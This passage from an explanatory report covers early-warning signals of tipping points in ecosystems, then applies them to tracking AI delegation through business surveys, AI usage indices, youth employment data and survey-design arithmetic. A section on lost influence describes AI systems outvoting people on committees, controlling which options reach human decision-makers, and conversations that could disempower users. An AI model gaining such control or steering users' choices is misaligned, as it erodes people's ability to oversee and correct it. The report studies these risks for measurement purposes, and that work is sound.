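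dΦ/dt = (1/ε)(Φ − Φ³/3 − μ) + random shocks

The driver μ rises steadily from 0. The fold is at μ = 2/3, and the simulations stop at 0.6, before the unit tips. ε is the system's response time divided by the time over which the driver changes, so at ε = 0.1 the system responds ten times faster than the driver changes.

Clarke and colleagues then arranged ten identical points in a ring and added mixing between neighbours, which evens out their differences as dispersal does. Stronger mixing increases the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations move together. This length is √(D/λ) for a mixing strength D, and they expressed it as a share of the ring's length.

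The signals over time were the variance and autocorrelation of the ring's average, calculated in a moving window after subtracting a smooth trend. The signals across space were the variance among the ten points at each moment and the similarity between the pattern around the ring at one time step and at the next.

Each combination of ε and correlation length had 5,000 simulated runs in which the driver rose and 5,000 in which it stayed constant. Skill was the probability that a run heading for the threshold showed a stronger signal than one that was not, so a perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

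Signals over time worked only when ε was below about 0.1. When the driver changes faster than this, the system can't keep up, and there are too few fluctuations to measure before it reaches the fold. The 0.1 limit applied only with the best possible window length, and a poorly chosen window could lower it to below 0.01. Mixing made no difference, because it moves material around the ring without changing the average.

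Signals across space retained some skill up to an ε of about 1, which means the driver could change about ten times as fast. But they failed once the correlation length was about as long as the ring, because all the points then rise and fall together and differ little from one another. Neither approach worked when the driver changed quickly and the mixing was strong.

Clarke and colleagues also moved the driver away from the fold, so any significant rise in a signal was a false alarm. Signals measured across space produced fewer false alarms, especially when the driver moved quickly.

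These limits are hard for the climate system to meet. The team roughly estimated ε for six parts of the Earth system, assuming that warming acts over about 50 years. The estimates included 20–300 for the Greenland ice sheet, 0.3–6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation and 1–4 for the Amazon rainforest. The lowest range was 0.1–1, for a system of ocean convection, so none of the six is clearly fast enough for signals over time. The team considers forests promising for signals across space because their correlation lengths are short, but by its own estimate the Amazon is at or beyond the limit for those signals too.

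The model also assumes that every point is identical and subject to the same driver. All ten points therefore approach the fold together, and averaging them does not dilute the signal. This makes the results for signals over time a best case for averaged data. If places differ permanently, for example in soil quality, part of the variance between them is unrelated to stability. Clarke and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to subtract this permanent pattern first.

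They also conjecture that signals across space can still work in areas much wider than the correlation length but much narrower than the distance over which the driver varies. For example, if vegetation fluctuates together over 1 kilometre and rainfall differs noticeably over 200 kilometres, blocks about 20 kilometres wide might be suitable. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture in the model.

### Connected populations

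Experiments with yeast support the idea that mixing weakens the signals. In *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013) took yeast populations that can collapse at a fold and connected them by moving some yeast between them every day. Two signals based on fluctuations rose before the connected populations collapsed, but less than in isolated populations. The team suggests that dispersal evened out local variation.

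A model with two patches shows how this can happen. In *Tipping Cascades in a Multi-patch System with Noise and Spatial Coupling*, Mallela and Hastings (2021) describe the population x₁ of one patch as

dx₁/dt = x₁(β₁ − (x₁ − 1)²) + d(x₂ − x₁) + random shocks

and the other patch in the same way. Here β₁ is the quality of the patch, and d is the rate at which individuals move between patches. An isolated population survives only if β₁ is above zero, and it also dies out if it becomes too sparse.

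If the two patches are identical and exchange individuals very quickly, they act as one population. Each patch's shocks spread over both, and independent shocks partly cancel out, so the variance in each patch is half that in an isolated patch. The dilution described earlier now affects the raw data, because measuring one patch in effect measures the average of two.

Exchange between patches also makes the variance rise by a smaller proportion, which matters more than the halving. According to their formula, the variance in an isolated patch rises 5.5-fold as its quality falls from 0.99 to 0.01. With the fastest exchange they simulated, it rises only 3.6-fold, because the patches blend more completely as local recovery slows.

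The signals also weaken if only one patch deteriorates while the other stays healthy. Individuals moving from the healthy patch help keep the other population alive, so the weaker signal may partly reflect a lower risk rather than only a loss of information.

Dai and colleagues proposed a signal that uses the connections between populations. If one place in a chain of populations is very poor, the populations beside it suffer too, and density returns to normal only some distance away. They call this distance the recovery length. It increased substantially before the yeast collapsed, and they suggest that it can give a better warning than fluctuations do.

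In a simple model with diffusion, the recovery length is proportional to √(D/λ), like the correlation length. If the recovery rate λ falls from 1 to 0.05, the recovery length becomes about 4.5 times as long. This is smaller than the twentyfold rise in variance, but researchers can measure the recovery length at one moment, without a long record of fluctuations. They need to know that dispersal has not changed, since more dispersal also lengthens it.

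### Uneven stress and irregular networks

Grazing that does the most damage to isolated plants can make a collapse harder to predict as well as more abrupt. In *Spatially heterogeneous stressors can alter the performance of indicators of regime shifts* (2018), Génin, Majumder and colleagues added this kind of uneven stress to three ecological models. Early-warning signals generally still rose as the ecosystems approached a shift. But in two of the models, when the uneven stress was strong, signals measured across space changed in the opposite direction or did not appear.

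But permanent differences between units can sometimes help. In *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025) tested six signals on 35 networks in which some units have many more connections than others. They used four models, including one of disease spread and one of species that benefit each other, and changed either the stress on the units or the strength of the connections, which gave ten kinds of test in total. The table shows how often four of the signals rose in a useful way before the first unit switched.

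| Signal | Successful on irregular networks | Successful on a regular grid |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) | 76% | 8 of 10 tests |
| Skewness (how lopsided the values are) | 69% | 2 of 10 tests |
| Moran's I (how similar neighbouring units are) | 48% | 5 of 10 tests |
| Kurtosis (how common extreme values are) | 42% | 1 of 10 tests |

When stress pushes units upwards, the well-connected ones usually approach their thresholds first and move away from the rest, which raises the coefficient of variation. On a regular grid, every unit has the same number of neighbours, so no group separates and the values stay fairly symmetrically distributed. Most earlier research used regular grids, and MacLaren and colleagues conclude that its results do not apply to irregular networks.

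No signal was best in every test. Moran's I, one of the most widely used, did well only in certain conditions, partly because it is a ratio. In some runs the numerator and denominator each gave a clear warning, but the ratio did not. Every simulation included a tipping point, so the percentages measure how often a signal detected one, not how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Problems with real maps

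Researchers who use real maps must first check that a pattern is not due to chance. Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014), in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, recommend comparing the map with versions whose cells have been randomly shuffled. Shuffling removes any similarity between neighbours, so if the pattern is real, the original should score clearly higher on a measure of that similarity, such as Moran's I. Shuffling can't test variance or skewness, because these depend only on the cells' values, not their positions.

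A pattern that passes this test may still have nothing to do with an approaching threshold. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* (Nijp, Temme and colleagues, 2019) gives several examples. An earlier study of the Serengeti-Mara savannah had found the expected signals along a rainfall gradient. When Nijp and colleagues laid a soil map over the vegetation map, the two were very similar, with forest mostly on clay in the valleys and loam in the uplands. In a dry woodland in Sudan, trees were sparse around scattered homesteads, probably because people cut firewood and kept livestock. The homesteads covered only about 10 square metres each and would be easy to miss in a large survey.

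A map that records only whether each cell has vegetation can also produce an early-warning signal by arithmetic alone. If a share p of the cells has vegetation, the variance is p(1 − p) however the plants are arranged, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.25 as cover falls from 90% to 50%. A steady loss of plants would produce this rise even if recovery had not slowed. Researchers often merge neighbouring cells into larger ones to avoid this problem, but in the Serengeti data the variance still followed the average cover closely after merging.

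The results also depend on how researchers define the states. The Sudanese images contained woodland, bare soil and reddish land probably covered by non-woody plants. Vegetation covered 80% of the area if Nijp and colleagues counted the reddish land as vegetated, and 47% if they counted it as bare. This choice changed two of the signals by well over 100%. The reddish land might be a third stable state.

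Coarse images also average the data. A pixel that covers both trees and bare ground mixes the two, and the pattern within it is lost. The longest satellite records tend to have the coarsest images, so researchers may have to choose between seeing small patches and long trends.

### Testing recovery directly

All of these signals use fluctuations or patterns to infer how fast a system recovers. Recovery can be measured more directly by damaging a small area and timing its regrowth. van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator for Loss of Ecosystem Resilience*, tried this in two simulated landscapes, a continuous area of 100 by 100 metres and a network of 100 patches. They removed all the vegetation from 1% or 5% of the landscape and measured how long it took to grow back at increasing levels of grazing or harvesting.

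Recovery slowed steadily as the landscape approached the point where it could no longer repair the damage. The cleared area is already in the other state and would stay there in isolation, so it recovers only because plants spread in from its surroundings. The test therefore measures how well the surrounding vegetation can push a front back, rather than critical slowing down in the strict sense, which concerns small disturbances.

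The test also worked in uneven landscapes, where plants in some places grew up to 20% faster or slower than average. At each level of harvesting, the team simulated 100 disturbances in random places. The average recovery rate fell clearly as harvesting increased, but individual results varied widely. Correcting for the size of the cleared area, or for the number of neighbouring patches, reduced this variation. In the patchy landscape, a growing share of the cleared patches never recovered, although the damage did not spread. The growing share of failed recoveries could itself be a useful warning.

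Healthy units elsewhere do not dilute the result of a direct test, as they do a regional average, and the researchers know exactly when the disturbance happened and how large it was. But the test can cause the collapse it is meant to predict. When plants dispersed slowly and the landscape was near its threshold, clearing just 1% of the continuous landscape made all of it collapse. Small plots are safer but give a weaker signal. In a well-mixed system, such as a small pond, local damage quickly spreads out over the whole, so van de Leemput and colleagues recommend monitoring the total instead.

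A local test can also miss the units most at risk. If one unit in 100 is close to its threshold, a test of ten randomly chosen units will miss it 90% of the time. Fires, storms and disease outbreaks provide many more disturbances than researchers could create, and satellites can record how quickly each damaged area recovers. But these disturbances differ in size and severity, so a slow recovery may simply mean that the damage was worse.

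## What do current measures of AI delegation show at different levels of detail?

Researchers can test a single lake directly, but few organisations publish records of how much work they have handed to AI. The available figures mostly count firms that use AI, conversations with one company's AI model, or jobs in occupations that AI might affect, so they measure AI delegation only in part or indirectly.

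### Use, delegation and lost influence

A bank uses AI if software summarises its loan applications while staff make every decision. It delegates to AI if the software approves and rejects applications itself. Its staff lose influence if they can no longer change the outcome, perhaps because there are too many decisions to check or nobody remembers how to assess an application.

These three quantities can change separately. The bank can delegate every decision and still keep its influence, as long as staff can spot errors, overrule the software and take the work back. Staff who sign every decision themselves can have little influence if they approve whatever the software recommends. A rise in use or delegation is therefore only weak evidence that people are losing control.

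### What business surveys count

One of the main official sources is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It is published every two weeks, covers all businesses with employees except farms, and includes regional and subsector detail (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data*, 2026). Each round surveys 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so each business answers only every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

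Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists answers to the survey's main AI question, which is whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks. The national share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, and never changed by more than 1.4 percentage points between consecutive surveys. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1% to 27.6% and changed by as much as 3.5 points between surveys. It fell by 3.0 points in one survey and rose by 3.2 in the next, so many of the sector's larger movements are probably sampling noise.

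The national figure also combines firms that use AI at very different rates. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in spring 2026 at about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail. The rates for information and finance had not changed significantly since December.

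The largest jump in the series came from a change in the questionnaire. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the share jumped to about 18% when the bureau asked about any business function. In October 2026, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The share hardly moved, going from 24.6% before the change to 24.2% and then 25.0%.

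A yes-or-no question about AI use makes every firm's adoption look sudden, even if its use grew slowly. A firm that drafts one advertisement with AI and a firm that runs its whole customer service on it would both answer yes. The bureau therefore added a supplement that covers 15 business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three functions or fewer, and about 66% used it only to help workers with tasks. The other AI users make up about 6% of all firms, which is a rough upper limit on the share that had AI carry out tasks in workers' place.

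Whether a firm counts as using AI can depend on whose use is measured. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for their own tasks, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it. Some other firms had adopted AI, but their workers did not use it for their tasks.

Surveys that count people or larger firms give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the BTOS with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, cites data from Ramp, an expense management company.

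| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms that use AI, each counted once (BTOS) | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| US individuals who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp's business clients that pay for AI | Over 50% |
| Firms that use AI, according to executives in four countries | 69% |

These figures date from late 2025 to mid-2026. Technology firms are overrepresented among Ramp's clients. A high share of users can also go with light use. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

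Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. It collects these figures once a year, so they cannot show whether a country or sector changed steadily over the year or within a single month.

### What AI companies record

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on samples of conversations with its AI model, Claude. The online edition has data for every US state and hundreds of occupations. But Anthropic assigns each conversation to the occupation that normally does that kind of task, whatever the user's own job. The index therefore cannot show how the members of one occupation, or the staff of one firm, change the way they work.

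The index separates automated from assisted use. Use is automated if someone gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, with little further input, and assisted if they work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, as automated, compared with about 50% of use on its chat service. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the assisted share had risen slightly in both by February.

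Automated use is close to AI delegation, but these figures are shares of the work people bring to Claude, not of all their work. If a firm gave Claude 1% of its tasks and automated 77% of those, it would have delegated less than 1% of all its tasks.

In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) also rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for programming and other long tasks, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

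About two thirds of the 0.37 points came from people leaving more to Claude on the same kind of task. The other third came from differences in what they asked for, since building an app leaves Claude more to decide than translating a text. A rise in average autonomy could therefore reflect only a change in the mix of tasks, just as replacing ordinary lakes with deep ones made the average lake look slower to recover. The mix does change quickly, as The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of chat use in three months.

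Earlier editions of the index used samples from a single week, but Anthropic now samples conversations throughout the day. In the new data, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. This change was sudden, but it was not a regime shift, because a deadline caused it and it reversed within days.

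The share of projects with AI coding agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, more than doubled after late 2025, according to an Anthropic study. The study also analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over roughly half a year. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to tell whether anyone's habits changed suddenly.

### Young workers and total employment

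Employment records are less direct evidence of delegation, but they allow a clearer comparison between a total and its parts. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP and grouped occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure whether anyone in the occupation uses AI.

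Researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap arose because employment in this age group fell by about 11% in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

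The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a monthly dashboard based on the same payroll source. The dashboard covers more than 730 occupations and 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a recorded occupation in November 2022. The table shows average annual employment growth from that month to April 2026 for the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

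| Occupations | All ages | Ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | +1.1% | −3.8% |
| Least exposed | +2.0% | +2.0% |

Young workers have so little effect on the total because there are few of them. They held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, and 66% of all jobs in the sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If young workers were as common in those occupations as elsewhere, the young workers in them held about 5% of all jobs in the sample. An 11% fall in this group would lower total employment by about 0.5% over three and a half years, or 0.15% a year, which ordinary growth among older workers can easily hide.

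Studies of larger groups find little effect on employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that two studies by the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear relationship between AI exposure and total employment. SIEPR reports that between 2022 and 2026 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 in the least exposed.

Firms report a similar pattern. In the BTOS supplement, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference, according to Tabarrok. Only about 18% of firms were using AI, so if all the firms that reported a change were AI users, about a quarter of AI users saw some effect, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the total.

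Results for recent graduates also depend on the group and the outcome. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the most exposed subjects started with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026. Both findings can be true because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates of all subjects, and someone who takes a worse job does not count as unemployed.

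The gap for young workers grew steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, but the underlying change may have been sudden. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. If firms cut such hiring by a fifth overnight, employment would take up to four years to fall by a fifth, because people already in these jobs would leave the age group gradually as they turned 26. The number of cars with catalytic converters similarly lagged behind new sales because existing cars were replaced gradually. Monthly hiring figures for each firm would therefore show a sudden change more clearly than employment figures.

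### Other explanations for the decline

The decline may not be due to AI, or only partly. SIEPR describes three other possible causes:

- The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Two studies found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those dates.
- Some firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back.
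- Remote work makes it harder to learn on the job, so firms have less reason to hire beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for interest rates and remote work. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them, which the other explanations would not obviously predict.

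But they also report evidence against a simple AI explanation. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on the details of the method.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not should be a more direct test, but the results conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites an American study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. It also cites a Danish study that found the same age pattern but no connection with whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations,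 but total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The evidence for a decline among young workers is therefore fairly strong, but it is unclear how much of the decline AI caused.

University enrolment is a more indirect measure of AI delegation. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12%, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). If computing students made up 5% of all undergraduates, a 12% fall would lower the total by only 0.6%, and slightly faster growth in other subjects would offset it. Enrolment reflects what students expect of the job market, so it could fall sharply even if employers had delegated little to AI. Students may also follow one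 another or the same headlines, which would link their choices.

### Measuring lost influence

Few of these sources address whether people are losing influence. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. People with a larger share of automated sessions reported learning as much as other users and were more likely to feel that AI had made their skills more valuable. The company acknowledges that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill. The respondents were also regular Claude users, and about 30% of them had computing or mathematical jobs.

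A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, addresses the question more directly by collecting indicators and news about AI's role in the economy, culture and the state. It aims to track gradual disempowerment, in which AI becomes indispensable to society while people's participation and influence decline. Its main difficulty is that indicators of AI's role can rise for opposite reasons. A programmer who lets AI write all of their code may achieve far more than before, or may no longer understand the program well enough to change it.

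In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, define influence in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a choice together. A minimal coalition is one that would no longer be decisive if any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people or AI systems.

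Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Minimal coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

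If AI systems replace the members of a five-person committee one at a time, AI's share of the seats rises by 20 percentage points with each replacement. Under majority rule, the AI systems can outvote the remaining people after the third replacement. Steady delegation can therefore cause a sudden loss of human influence within one committee. Across many committees with different sizes and voting rules, the same loss would look gradual.

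Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose influence. They may have fewer seats, AI systems may gain decision-making power, or AI systems may control which options reach the people who decide. Counting votes would miss the third. It would also miss an AI system's influence over a committee of five people who always follow its advice, so anyone applying the metrics must first establish who really decides.

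The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also meet this condition, so whether AI has taken over depends on who or what is in the coalition. The report proposes a way to measure influence but does not record how much of it people have lost. It recommends that organisations track these coalitions over time and check whether human decision-making could still be restored.

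### Has any single unit shifted suddenly?

None of these surveys, usage records or employment studies documents a sudden, self-maintaining shift to AI within one firm or occupation, and most do not follow the same unit's delegation over time. The closest case is Anthropic, which *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies from the inside.

By August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. One person can run several agents at once, and an agent's hour may achieve more or less than a person's, so this ratio doesn't measure the share of work that agents did. Over the same period, the junior share of the company's technical hiring fell. The team also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

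Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so employees now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Whether employees have lost influence depends on how well those tools reveal mistakes.

Anthropic is an unusual firm because it sells AI and has rebuilt much of its work around it. Rapid change alone also doesn't establish a regime shift without evidence that the company would not return to its old ways of working if AI became less useful or more expensive. Lost skills could prevent such a return, and some of the 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers the company surveyed in August 2025 worried about losing deeper technical competence or the ability to supervise AI effectively.

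## How finely would AI delegation have to be tracked?

Anthropic's study follows one unusual firm. To find out whether sudden shifts happen elsewhere, someone would have to ask many organisations the same questions repeatedly and publish the answers in enough detail. The earlier results on thresholds, coupling and averaging suggest a design for such a survey, but it is only an inference, and its numbers are worked examples because nobody has yet measured the thresholds of real organisations.

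### What should count as one unit?

Official statistics group firms by sector, such as finance or retail. But a bank may let software block suspicious card payments years before it lets software approve mortgages. If other banks do the same, card-fraud checks will switch to software at about the same time across banks, without the whole finance sector switching at once. A useful unit for tracking delegation is a group whose members switch at about the same time. This may often be one type of decision within one type of institution.

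Even a single company can contain several such units. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that use of coding agents grew faster among the company's researchers than in its other teams. But people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A company-wide average would mix work that agents largely do with decisions that people make.

Results can change when someone redraws the boundaries between groups, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose every insurer has delegated 90% of its decisions on claims and 10% of its decisions on new policies, and the two kinds of decision are equally common.

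| | Large insurers | Small insurers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New policies | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All decisions | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Grouping the data by type of decision shows a gap of 80 percentage points, while grouping the same data by size of insurer shows no gap and makes it look as if every insurer has handed over about half of every type of decision. Both groupings have two groups, so adding detail helps only if the boundaries follow the pattern of switching. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the measured similarity between AI models also depends on researchers' choices, including the baseline and which models and test questions they include.

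Anyone who tries enough group boundaries will eventually find a jump by chance. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the groups with data from some organisations and checking them on others. If switching dates have a standard deviation of 5 months across all organisations and 3 months within groups, the grouping explains 64% of the variance (1 − 9/25). If the standard deviation within groups is also 5 months, the grouping explains none of it and is useless for this purpose.

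The units tracked can also be too small. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses individual conversations with AI assistants. In some, the AI wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, and users appeared to follow them word for word. In the feedback data, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. This is useful evidence about individuals, but a sample of separate conversations can't show whether a court or a bank has changed how it makes decisions.

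The survey also needs a rule for when an organisation has switched. Asking who signs off on decisions is not enough, because AI systems can in effect decide even when people formally keep the final say, as *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues. Asking how often staff overrule the AI is better but still ambiguous, since a low rate may mean only that the AI is rarely wrong. An organisation could test whether its staff still catch the AI's mistakes by planting a few bad recommendations and counting how many they reject.

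### How many respondents does it take to see a jump?

Suppose researchers survey 25 organisations in each of 1,000 such groups, or cells, asking whether AI made most of the decisions in question last month without a person approving each one. If the true share in a cell is 20%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.2 × 0.8/25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The estimated change between two surveys, each with a fresh sample, has a standard error of about 11 points.

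Among 1,000 cells, a few will show large changes by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm at about 5%, the survey needs a threshold that chance alone would exceed only once in 20,000 comparisons, which is about four standard errors, or 46 points. About nine in ten jumps from 20% to 80% would exceed that threshold, but only about one in ten jumps from 20% to 50% would.

A 60-point jump in the cell would add only 0.3 points to the national figure, even if the cell were unusually large and made up 0.5% of the total. With all 25,000 responses combined, the change in the national figure has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points, so the jump would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

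Finer cells leave fewer respondents in each, so they are not always better. The table shows the same 25,000 responses divided in three ways, assuming that one thousandth of the organisations jump together from 20% to 80%.

| Number of cells | Responses per cell | Rise needed to stand out | Actual rise in the affected cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 25 | 46 points | 60 points |
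| 5,000 | 5 | No rise is large enough | 60 points |

With 100 cells, the organisations that switched are mixed with nine times as many that did not. With 5,000 cells, even a change from none of five respondents to all five is too weak as evidence of a switch, because it would happen by chance in one of the cells about 40% of the time. The best cells are therefore about as large as the groups that switch together, which is another reason to find those groups first.

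Surveying the same organisations each time makes smaller changes detectable. If the correlation between an organisation's successive answers is 0.8, the smallest detectable change falls from 46 points to about 28. Repeat surveys also show which organisations switched and whether any switched back.

Follow-up questions can catch smaller jumps. With fresh samples and a threshold of only 24 points, the survey would flag nearly three quarters of jumps from 20% to 50%, along with about 26 of 1,000 unchanged cells. Questioning 100 more organisations in each flagged cell would remove most of the false alarms with only a few thousand extra responses. In cells with fewer than 25 members, such as mortgage approvals at a country's five largest banks, the survey could question every member, which leaves no sampling error.

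### How often would the survey have to run?

AI capability partly drives AI delegation, and it is growing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability, such as 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the 50% horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

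Suppose the first organisation delegates a type of decision when AI can handle 10-hour tasks, and the last when it can handle 160-hour tasks. Their thresholds then span four doublings in task length. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI passes all the thresholds in about 14 months. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the four doublings, the share of organisations that become able to delegate between one survey and the next is as follows.

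| Time between surveys | Share that can switch in between |
|---|---|
| One year | 83% |
| Three months | 21% |
| One month | 7% |
| Two weeks | 3% |

A yearly survey could therefore miss almost the whole sequence. It would show that most organisations had switched, but not whether they had switched one by one or all in the same week. Monthly surveys would be frequent enough to tell these apart.

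The 14-month estimate depends on several uncertain assumptions. The doubling time is among the firmer ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the doubling time to account for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and it changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift the date when AI passes a given threshold by about four months, without changing the length of the sequence much.

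Each doubling of task length may not add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The steps are more even beyond 30 minutes, so this matters less for tasks that take many hours.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that AI capabilities vary greatly by type of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and adds that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. If the horizon for some kind of office work doubles every 7 months, four doublings take 28 months. Different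 doubling times across types of work would spread the switches out further and make the total change more gradually.

Performance in real work may also lag behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data OpenAI and Google published on their own AI use. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, it calculates that the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a lag of 18 months if both grow at METR's pace. Naam argues that the internal figures are growing much more slowly. If so, yearly surveys might be less inadequate than the table suggests.

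Organisations may also switch together for administrative reasons. If they all decide on new systems in a yearly budget round, those that crossed their thresholds at different times during the year would switch at once. The total would then jump even though no organisation had influenced another. Asking each organisation when it made its decision, as well as when the new system started, would help identify such cases.

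### Why forecasting a shift needs far more data

Two good surveys are enough to detect a jump after it has happened, but forecasting one from early-warning signals would require a long time series for every unit and far more respondents.

Suppose the true share in a cell fluctuates around 20% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so its variance is 4. Sampling 25 organisations adds a variance of 64. If the true variance doubles as the cell nears its threshold, the measured variance rises only from 68 to 72, or 6%. Sampling error would also hide a rise in autocorrelation, because each month's new sample has its own errors. Even a true autocorrelation of 0.9 would appear as 0.05. To reduce the sampling variance to 4, the survey would need 400 respondents per cell, or 400,000 in total.

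Even with perfect data, detecting a doubling of the variance would take about 21 months of monthly figures before the change and another 21 after it, according to the formula used earlier for averaged data. AI's time horizon would double nearly 12 times in those three and a half years.

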